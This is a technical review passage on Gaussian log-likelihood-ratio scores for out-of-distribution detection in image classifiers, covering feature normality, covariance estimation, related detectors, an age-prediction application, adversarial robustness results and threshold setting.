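*GHOST* attributes the rejection rates near 3% to chance. But it used Holm's correction, which keeps the probability of any false rejection in a family of tests below 5%, so most of these rejections probably reflect real departures from a Gaussian. The correction also makes each test very strict, so many of the distributions that passed may not be Gaussian either.

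Tests that examine several variables jointly tend to reject normality. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applied the Henze–Zirkler test to a network's ten logits and rejected normality for all ten handwritten digits. The test used logits rather than penultimate features, with 500 random samples of them for each image. With that many samples, a test detects departures too small to matter. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) criticizes Mardia's test, also a joint test, for this and instead plots the clusters with fitted ellipses. The plots use t-SNE, which distorts distances, so a neat ellipse is also weak evidence about normality.

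Researchers also disagree about whether class Gaussians suit earlier layers, whose likelihoods FOOD's final detector uses. Ndiour and colleagues consider them appropriate only at the penultimate layer. In a DenseNet, however, *Igeood* (2022) found that features looked Gaussian in the earlier layers but sometimes not in the last block. It tested features one at a time, which may explain the difference.

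Testing features one at a time can miss the departures from a Gaussian that break a distance score. Suppose a class has 1,024 independent features, but half of its images lie 10% farther from the class mean than a Gaussian implies and half lie 10% closer. Each feature's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are, rises from 3 to only 3.12. With 1,300 images, about what ImageNet has per class, the kurtosis estimate has a sampling error of 0.14, so a test would rarely detect the increase.

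The squared distance adds up all 1,024 features, and the same 10% changes it by about 20%. Its standard deviation among ID images is about 210, but the Gaussian model predicts 45. A threshold calculated from the model to keep 95% of these images would keep only about half. In practice the threshold comes from ID data, so it keeps 95%, but it is so loose that it also accepts many more OOD inputs.

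The non-Gaussian features in this example barely affect the LLR. With a tied covariance and a given predicted class, the LLR depends on a single linear combination of the features, and that combination is almost Gaussian here. A threshold calculated from the model would still keep 95% of in-distribution inputs. Only the projections of the features onto the directions that separate the classes have to be Gaussian. This no longer holds when the classes have different covariances, as in FOOD, because the squared terms in the LLR don't cancel.

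### Non-negative features and small classes

Many convolutional networks end with a ReLU, which makes every penultimate feature non-negative, whereas a Gaussian also covers negative values. If a feature is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 before the ReLU, then afterwards half its values are exactly zero, its mean is 0.40 and its standard deviation is 0.58. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation puts a quarter of its probability below zero, where the feature has no values. Its upper tail is also far too thin, since feature values above 3 are about 300 times as common as they would be under that Gaussian.

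Most such networks then average each feature over positions in the image, which brings it closer to a Gaussian but evidently does not make it Gaussian. Chapman and Farvardin (2024), in *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, examined three convolutional networks on four image datasets. After the first layer, the Gaussian fitted very poorly, and two skewed distributions, the gamma and the Weibull, fitted best. The tails generally grew longer with depth, although on the two easier datasets they shortened abruptly at the last layer.

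These measurements appear to pool the classes, which makes them weaker evidence against class Gaussians. A feature that responds to only one class in ten is low for most images and high for a few, so it has a long tail overall even if it is Gaussian within each class. Pairs of features were also nearly unrelated at ordinary values but tended to be very high together. This finding matters more for FOOD's diagonal covariances, which treat such features as independent and so may count the same evidence twice.

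Rare activations are another problem for class-specific variances. Suppose a feature is 0 in 99% of a class's images and 1 in the rest. Its variance is 0.0099, so when it is active, it adds 99 to the image's squared distance from the class mean and lowers the log-likelihood under that class by about 50. If that is the predicted class, the LLR may wrongly flag an ordinary image. If the feature is often active in the predicted class but rarely in the others, it raises the LLR by about 50, which can push an unfamiliar image over the threshold.

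Small classes make this worse. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a feature active in one image in a thousand has a 61% chance of being inactive in all 500. The estimated variance is then zero, so the penalty for a later image that activates the feature depends on the minimum variance the programmer chose.

With full covariances, small classes cause trouble even if the features are perfectly Gaussian. If $n$ images determine the mean and covariance of $d$ features, the expected squared distance of a new image from the same class is

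$$d\,\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}$$

With 768 features and 1,300 training images per class, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a new image to its class mean averages 1,884, compared with 767 for the training images. The distance is inflated because the estimated covariance fits random variation in the training set. The LLR would cancel this inflation only if it were the same for every class, but each class's covariance is estimated separately and has its own errors. Using diagonal variances largely avoids the problem. With 500 images per class, the inflation is only 0.6%, and each estimated variance is typically off by about 6%.

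### A worse density model that detects better

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested whether a closer fit improves detection. It modelled the penultimate features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per ImageNet class, then moved the covariance in steps from its estimated value towards the identity matrix. Each step worsened the fit, as measured by the likelihood of held-out ID images, but raised the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, which contains unfamiliar classes in a familiar photographic style.

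The main text describes a covariance for each class, while the appendix describes a single shared one. A single covariance is more plausible, because ImageNet has too few images per class to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for a ResNet-50's 2,048 features. With a single covariance, the end point is ordinary Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One direction has a variance of 4, a hundred others have a variance of 0.01, and OOD inputs differ from ID inputs only by a shift of 6 in the first direction. With the correct covariance, the shift adds 9 to the average squared distance, but the noise from all the directions has a standard deviation of 14, so the two groups overlap heavily. With the identity matrix, the shift adds 36 and the standard deviation falls to 5.7. This makes detection easy, even though the identity matrix lowers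 the average log-likelihood of ID inputs by about 182.

The improvement comes from giving less weight to directions in which the ID features hardly vary. If those directions carry no information about the class, the LLR with a tied covariance already ignores them, so giving them less weight would not improve it. The experiment covered only the density, so it is unknown whether the LLR improves as the covariance approaches the identity. The paper found that the relative distance, which also cancels uninformative directions, did better than the plain distance on ResNets but about the same or worse on vision transformers.

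Earlier results seemed to favour fitting the features more closely. Ahuja and colleagues compared a tied covariance with separate class covariances in three networks, using unfamiliar and adversarial images. Separate covariances raised the average AUROC by 1.5 points at the outermost layer and by 9 points two layers further in, where the tied model fits worst. But at the outermost layer of a DenseNet shown house numbers, the tied model did better, at 77.2% against 75.2%.

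The two findings are compatible. Ahuja and colleagues first used principal component analysis to discard the directions that held the last 0.5% of the variance. The ResNet-50 experiment improved detection by reducing the influence of low-variance directions like these. Once they are gone, a better description of the remaining directions can improve detection.

### Why a good density can rank unknown inputs badly

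The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best ranking depends on the OOD density as well as the ID density, so even a perfect model of the ID data is not enough to determine it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a one-variable example. ID inputs have a mean of 0, OOD inputs have a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. A mean of 0 fits the ID data exactly, but the density score is then the same at −2 and 2, although OOD inputs are common at 2 and almost absent at −2. The AUROC is 85.5%. Moving the model's mean to −2 makes it fit the ID data badly but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, which is essentially the highest possible.

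A likelihood ratio reaches an AUROC of 92.1% without making the ID density less accurate. The log-ratio of the two Gaussians is $2-2x$, which correctly treats low values as ID. But if the OOD mean is actually −2, the same ratio gets 7.9%, while the plain density still gets 85.5%. The ratio improves detection by assuming a specific alternative, which for the LLR is the other known classes.

Another advantage of the ratio of two densities is that it does not depend on how the data are expressed. If we replace $x$ by $e^x$ in the example, the ID density peaks at the point that was originally $x = -1$, so a density score is now higher there than at the point that was $x = 0$. The ratio is unchanged because the same correction factor multiplies both densities and cancels.

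When the densities are fitted Gaussians, the LLR is invariant to only some transformations of the features. Refitting the Gaussians after a nonlinear transformation generally changes how the LLR ranks inputs. With full covariances, refitting after an invertible linear transformation changes neither the LLR nor the ranking by density. With diagonal covariances, even a rotation can change both, so FOOD's score depends partly on which axes the network happens to use.

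### The wider objection

The paper's larger claim is that no score can compensate for features that a network learned only to separate its own classes. It estimates the resulting error by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and treating the classifier's remaining error as irreducible. For the largest network tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, this error was still above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

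Not knowing which directions matter adds further error. In the paper, using OOD data to choose them raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals.

This objection applies fully to the LLR, since the ratio uses the same features and its directions are fixed without any OOD data. But the word "irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier only measures how well a linear boundary can separate the data, and a curved boundary might do better. A detector with an error of 5% can also still be useful.

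The paper describes an explicit "anything else" class as the most natural remedy, but reports that it was fragile. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, classified bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice. The LLR doesn't need examples for an extra class, but its stand-in for OOD inputs can be just as unrepresentative.

### More flexible densities in feature space

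If the Gaussian shape were the main obstacle, a model that can learn almost any shape should do much better. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, fitted a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in many small steps, to the features of pretrained image networks. Running the steps backwards maps a feature vector to a point in the noise, whose density is known. The density of the original vector can then be calculated from that known density and the total amount by which the steps stretch or compress space.

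A diffusion model trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs, but one trained on the penultimate features of a ResNet-18 correctly gave the CIFAR-10 photographs the higher likelihood. So the well-known failure of likelihoods on images does not mean that densities in feature space will fail too.

Ding and colleagues also tested networks trained without labels, with ImageNet as the ID data. They compared the diffusion density with the distance to an input's nearest neighbours among the training features and with a residual score, which measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data. The average AUROCs over four OOD datasets were:

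| Network | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MAE | 66.56% | 65.48% | 63.76% |
| DINO | 87.31% | 90.02% | 87.18% |
| DINOv2 | 93.10% | 92.19% | 93.16% |

The features matter far more here than the density model. The flexible density never clearly beats the simpler scores, but every score improves by more than 26 points from the worst network to the best. On MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, the diffusion density reaches only 41.44% on iNaturalist, which is worse than chance.

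When labels are available, Ding and colleagues condition the model on the predicted class, and report that this version beats most established methods. It uses only the density of that class. Subtracting the average log-density under the other classes would turn it into an LLR without Gaussians. They did not try this. It would take one evaluation per class, so at their reported speed of 1,500 feature vectors per second, a model with a thousand classes would process 1.5 images per second. An accurate density for each class would also not make the other classes resemble real OOD inputs.

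### Training the features to fit

Another approach keeps the Gaussians and changes the features. In *Variational- and metric-based deep latent space for out-of-distribution detection*, Dinari and Freifeld (2022) object to thresholding class densities because deep features are often far from Gaussian and many OOD inputs fall well inside the Gaussians of known classes. They train an additional model on top of a network to produce a new feature space. One loss makes each class nearly Gaussian, with about the same spread in every direction. Two others separate the classes, and the training also keeps the classes far from the origin, which leaves the area around it free for OOD inputs.

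The LLR works best in almost exactly this arrangement, except that training on ID data cannot make OOD inputs fall in the empty middle. Dinari and Freifeld report state-of-the-art results without using any OOD data. But their score also weights the class likelihoods by how well the model reconstructs its input, so the results do not show how much the Gaussian shape contributes.

Tightening the clusters may even hurt OOD detection. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which penalises the squared distance between an input's features and its class centre. FOOD's likelihood term would be the same penalty, up to a constant factor, if every covariance were fixed to the identity. With CenterLoss, accuracy rose from 93.11% to 93.40%, but the average AUROC over three OOD datasets fell from 94.83% to 93.66%.

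The evidence is weak. Each figure comes from one training run, and the difference of 1.17 points is not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.85 across five runs of the version with CenterLoss. The score also passes through a small network trained to recognise house numbers and random noise as OOD, so it does not isolate the effect on the Gaussians.

Still, the result is plausible. A loss that pulls known inputs towards the class centres can pull OOD inputs towards them too. If it halves both the spread within each class and the distance from OOD inputs to the nearest centre, a distance score detects them no better than before. For the LLR, tighter classes help only if OOD features stay near the middle. Ray did not test a ratio or record where the OOD features moved.

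### Which features suit Mahalanobis detectors

If closeness to a Gaussian doesn't reliably predict how well detection works, some other property of the features might. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, looked for one in a range of pretrained transformers, with ImageNet as the ID data. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor, since networks whose accuracy differed by more than ten points often detected OOD images about equally well.

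The best predictor they found combines two measurements of ID features. The local intrinsic dimensionality $m$ describes how many directions the features spread in around a typical point. Doubling the radius around that point multiplies the number of neighbours by about $2^m$. The second measurement, $|s|$, is the steepness of a line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances, ordered from largest to smallest. It is high when a few directions hold most of the variation. Across networks, a lower product $m|s|$ correlated with better detection for both the nearest-class and the relative distance.

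Janiak and colleagues then used the product to adjust the features. They divided each feature vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$, so that $\beta=0$ changes nothing and $\beta=1$ gives every vector the same length, as in *Mahalanobis++*. They chose $\beta$ for each network from ID data alone. The average FPR95 over twelve networks and five OOD datasets was:

| Score | Original features | Equal length | Chosen $\beta$ |
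|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest-class distance | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Relative distance | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |

The gains are small, and the rule behind them usually picks the $\beta$ with the highest product within a network, even though low products are better when comparing networks. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not determine the pattern within one. The product is therefore more useful as evidence that geometry matters than as a target for training.

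In their tests of individual directions, a vision transformer that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet detected out-of-distribution inputs best when the score used mainly the directions with the least variance. Moving the covariance of its features towards the identity would reduce the weight of those directions, so the improvement on the ResNet-50 may not extend to such networks.

Janiak and colleagues did not test the LLR, which may depend on different properties. Their explanation concerns how much a single squared distance varies among ID inputs. The LLR contains no squared term when the covariance is tied, and is a difference between squared distances when covariances are class-specific. The relative distance is also such a difference, and they note that its performance depends partly on how the two parts cancel.

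A more natural predictor of how well the LLR works is the separation of the class means relative to the spread within classes. Janiak and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to increase the separation while leaving the spread about the same, which should favour the LLR. FOOD's fine-tuning starts from a classifier already trained on the same classes, so it may increase the separation less.

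## How does the score fare in use and against inputs made to fool it?

Only one published study, on age prediction by Cao and colleagues, seems to have used the ratio beyond detection benchmarks. They used it to choose training images, not to reject inputs in a running system.

Software support is also limited. PyTorch-OOD's *Detectors* page lists the nearest-class and relative Mahalanobis distances, a Gaussian mixture detector and fDBD, but neither GLOD nor FOOD. Amit and colleagues' GitHub code specifies PyTorch 1.5.1 and Python 3.8.3, so a new user would probably have to update it.

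### Filtering training images for age prediction

Cao and colleagues treated each age as a class. They merged four collections of face photographs into a training set of 107,404 images, balanced as far as possible by age, ethnicity and gender. Some groups were still scarce at some ages, so they made 100,000 copies of existing photographs with changed geometry and colours. They scored the copies by LLR and added 20,000 of them to the training set.

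They then retrained four networks and tested them on two separate collections, CACD and AFAD. The errors below are mean absolute errors in years, averaged over the four networks:

| Altered images added | Error, CACD | Error, AFAD | Fairness, ethnicity | Fairness, gender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.77 | 7.11 | 70.5 | 81.0 |
| Random choice | 4.65 | 7.08 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| Without the lowest 5% by LLR | 4.53 | 7.01 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
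| Without the lowest and highest 5% | 4.64 | 7.05 | 69.5 | 78.0 |
| Only the lowest and highest 5% | 4.62 | 7.03 | 67.0 | 80.0 |

The fairness score is the percentage of ages at which the average predictions for all groups are close together. The main text sets the limit for "close" at three years, but the formula in the appendix uses half that.

Dropping the lowest-scoring images gave the smallest errors and the best fairness by ethnicity. It also restored most of the fairness by gender that was lost with the random choice, but left it a point below the result with no added images.

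The last row does not fit this explanation well. If images with a low LLR harm accuracy, a selection made up only of extremes should do worst, but it had slightly lower errors than the random choice on both collections and was worst only on fairness by ethnicity. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a tenth of a year may be noise.

It is also unclear which images' scores set the 5% cut-offs. If the cut-offs came from the 100,000 altered images, the two tails would hold only 10,000 images, too few for the last row. They may instead come from the training images, in which case the filter may have removed far more than 5% of the altered images.

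The type of alteration mattered more than the filter. Two other methods of altering images gave errors on CACD of 4.58 and 5.04 years, and the second is worse than adding no altered images. Cao and colleagues apparently applied the LLR filter to all three methods, since the error they report for their own is the filtered one. The filter evidently did not remove all the harmful images.

This design can show whether filtering by LLR helps to train an age predictor, but not how well LLR detects OOD inputs. Nobody labelled the altered images as ID or OOD, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that no such ground truth can be obtained. Every altered image still shows a face of known age, so the study does not test inputs from outside the trained classes. It also does not compare LLR with any other filter, and softmax confidence might have worked just as well.

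A low LLR here can also result from ambiguous age, since neighbouring ages look almost the same. An ordinary photograph of a 34-year-old fits the classes for 33 and 35 nearly as well as the class for 34, so the filter may have removed faces of ambiguous age along with unrealistic ones.

The best network, a DenseNet-121, had errors of 4.13 years on CACD and 6.75 years on AFAD, compared with 4.17 and 7.58 for Microsoft Azure's commercial system. But Cao and colleagues compared the filter settings on the same two collections, which favours their system, and the balanced training set also contributed to the result.

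### Deliberate manipulation

The LLR is differentiable, so anyone with access to the network can calculate how each pixel affects it. FOOD uses this to make its artificial OOD images. Amit and colleagues report that an ID image's LLR usually falls below the threshold within one to four steps.

This shows that the score is sensitive to changes that make a familiar image look unfamiliar, which in use would cause a false alarm. Amit and colleagues did not test the opposite attack, which raises the score of an OOD input so that the system accepts it. The number of steps is also a poor measure of how visible the change is, because a step is larger where the score is steeper, and they do not report how much the pixels changed.

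Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested the more dangerous direction on related scores. The network was a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, which detected unaltered OOD images very well. Fort then altered 128 OOD images to look more familiar to each score, with no colour value changing by more than one level out of 255:

| OOD dataset | Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
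|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest-class distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| SVHN | Nearest-class distance | 99.40% | 34.47% |
| SVHN | Relative distance | 97.19% | 43.22% |

In four of the five cases, the altered OOD images usually scored higher than ID images. The relative distance was most robust on CIFAR-10, but on house numbers it too fell below chance.

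The relative distance's advantage also depended on image size. The network takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, which gives an attacker many values to change. When Fort allowed changes only to the original 32 by 32 pixels, the nearest-class distance kept an AUROC of 93.11% on CIFAR-10, and the relative distance kept 90.13%.

Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. Under attack, the relative distance had an AUROC of 78.64% with both networks and about 69% with either alone. The paper reports that the attack lowered the two-network AUROC by 9.05 points, but its own AUROCs give a drop of 19.05.

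These results suggest that the LLR could be either harder or easier to fool than the plain distance. A tiny change in a feature with very little variance can greatly change the plain distance, but the relative distance and an LLR with a tied covariance largely cancel such features, which may make them harder to manipulate. But only the LLR gives better scores to features that lie too far out, so an attacker only has to produce a strong response to any one class, without matching a typical member of it.

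The closest test is on fDBD, which also averages the gaps between the top logit and the others. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, attacked it on ResNet-18 networks with a limit of four levels out of 255. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, average AUROC fell to 58.89% when ID images were altered to look unfamiliar and to 43.52% when OOD images were altered to look familiar. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 32.94% and 30.40%. Making OOD images look familiar, which FOOD's tests leave out, therefore damaged fDBD at least as much as the opposite attack.

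Stoica and colleagues also propose a defence. It scores 25 noisy copies of an input, takes the median, and adds a bonus if the scores are stable and the median is high enough to look in-distribution. Under the same attacks on CIFAR-10, this raised fDBD's AUROC to 74.34% and 74.58%. On CIFAR-100, with a limit of eight levels, the AUROC stayed below chance in both directions. The main tests attacked the underlying score, not the smoothed one, so an attacker who knows about the smoothing might succeed more often. The defence also needs 25 passes through the network, which would cancel FOOD's speed advantage.

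Many robustness benchmarks pose an easier problem, in which the attacker targets the classifier but not the detector. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two kinds of attack and test only attacks on the classifier. The attacker alters an in-distribution image until the network mislabels it, and the detector should then flag the image. The attacker in the main adversarial benchmark of *TriScore* (2026) also ignores the OOD score.

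Even so, Lorenz and colleagues found that none of their 16 detectors performed adequately. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the AUROCs under two attacks were:

| Score | Strong iterative attack | Attack that changes as little as possible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.08% | 60.76% |
| Top logit | 0.12% | 63.37% |
| Nearest-class distance | 99.95% | 49.18% |
| Relative distance | 95.23% | 65.11% |

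The strong attack pushes the features far towards a wrong class. The logit becomes very high, but the features no longer resemble those of any real class, so the distance detects the attack. With tied covariance, the LLR is a difference between logits, so it would probably accept most of these images. The subtler attack stops soon after the predicted class changes, and no score in the table detects it well.

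Researchers also disagree about what a detector should do with an attacked ID image. Lorenz and colleagues want it flagged because the classifier's answer is wrong. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sees no need to treat such images as OOD, and proposes training the network so that both classification and detection withstand attacks. For the LLR, this disagreement matters less than the lack of evidence, since nobody appears to have published a test in which an attacker tries to raise the score.

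### Choosing and setting thresholds

A single threshold is simple, but it can reject a much larger share of ID inputs from one class than from another. Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed LLRs, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5. A shared threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs lies at 23.6. It rejects 10% of the second class and almost none of the first. An input assigned to the first class with an LLR of 30 would pass, although 99.9% of that class's members have higher LLRs.

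Separate thresholds for each class solve this but need more data. With 5,000 held-out images, a shared threshold meant to reject 5% typically misses that rate by about 0.3 percentage points. With 50 images for one class, the typical error is about 3 points. A new member of a class scores below the lowest of $n$ held-out members with probability $1/(n+1)$, so with fewer than 19 images, even a threshold at the lowest score rejects more than 5% on average. A shared threshold works better for classes that small. Images should be grouped by predicted class because the true class is unavailable in deployment.

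The threshold should be set on images from outside the training set, because training images have more tightly clustered features and score too high. Even if the training images' LLRs have the same mean as those of new images and half the spread, a threshold that rejects 5% of training images will reject about 21% of new ones. *TriScore* and Stoica and colleagues both set their thresholds on held-out ID data. FOOD already uses its validation images to guide training, so a separate, untouched set would be safer for the final threshold.

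The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID inputs, may not suit the application. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD. The detector raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 ID inputs. The ratio alone reached a TNR95 of 56.7% on house numbers with a CIFAR-100 network, and at that rate it catches about 57 of the 100 OOD inputs. Only about one alarm in ten is correct. A stricter limit on false alarms improves that proportion only if the detector still catches enough OOD inputs.

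### Keeping the Gaussians up to date

The Gaussians describe the features of one network. Any retraining can change those features, even if accuracy stays the same. For example, retraining could swap two features along with their last-layer weights. Every prediction would be unchanged, but the old means and variances would be applied to the wrong features.

After any such change to the network, the training-free version needs one new pass through the training data and a new threshold. FOOD also needs its fine-tuning repeated and its extra neuron retrained. New cameras or users can shift the scores even when the network stays the same, so the threshold also needs checking when they are introduced.

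Rare classes need particular care because FOOD estimates each class's variances separately. With 10 training images and 512 independent Gaussian features, the average squared distance of a new member to its own class is 724 instead of 512. The estimated variances also tend to make the Gaussian too narrow, which raises its density and partly offsets this effect. The log-likelihood is still about 77 too low, which can push an ordinary member of the class below the threshold. A tied covariance, which Fort uses, avoids estimating variances from so few examples. A compromise is to use pooled variances only for the rare classes.

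### Adding an absolute distance

The LLR can accept features that lie too far out or off to the side, so it makes sense to pair it with a check on the distance to the predicted class. The simplest rule accepts an input only if it passes both tests. If each test rejects 5% of ID inputs, the pair rejects between 5% and 10%. Setting each test to reject 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%.

In the equally spaced model with ten classes and $R=4.22$, the LLR alone accepts about 5% of OOD inputs scattered around the centre. Adding the distance test requires loosening the LLR threshold, which raises that share to about 11%, and the distance test rejects few of these inputs. Combining the two therefore helps only if enough OOD inputs are abnormal in ways the ratio misses.

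FOOD's own results are the best evidence for combining the two kinds of score. Amit and colleagues added the log-likelihoods of the best-fitting class in earlier layers to the LLR. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, TNR95 changed as follows:

| OOD dataset | Ratio alone | Ratio plus likelihoods | Full FOOD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SVHN | 56.7% | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| LSUN | 34.7% | 71.1% | 96.0% |
| iSUN | 29.4% | 64.4% | 93.4% |
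| Tiny ImageNet | 28.6% | 61.5% | 91.6% |

The gain from the plain sum is 33 to 36 points on the three resized datasets but under 10 on the house numbers, which were not resized, so some of the gain may come from traces left by resizing. The sum also leaves out the likelihood in the penultimate layer, so it doesn't test the simplest pairing, in which both scores use the same features.

The only evidence against that pairing is indirect and comes from *MahaVar*, where Kim and Yoon tried blends that did not succeed. An absolute distance also cannot detect OOD inputs that fall inside the Gaussians of known classes, which are the inputs that concern Dinari and Freifeld.
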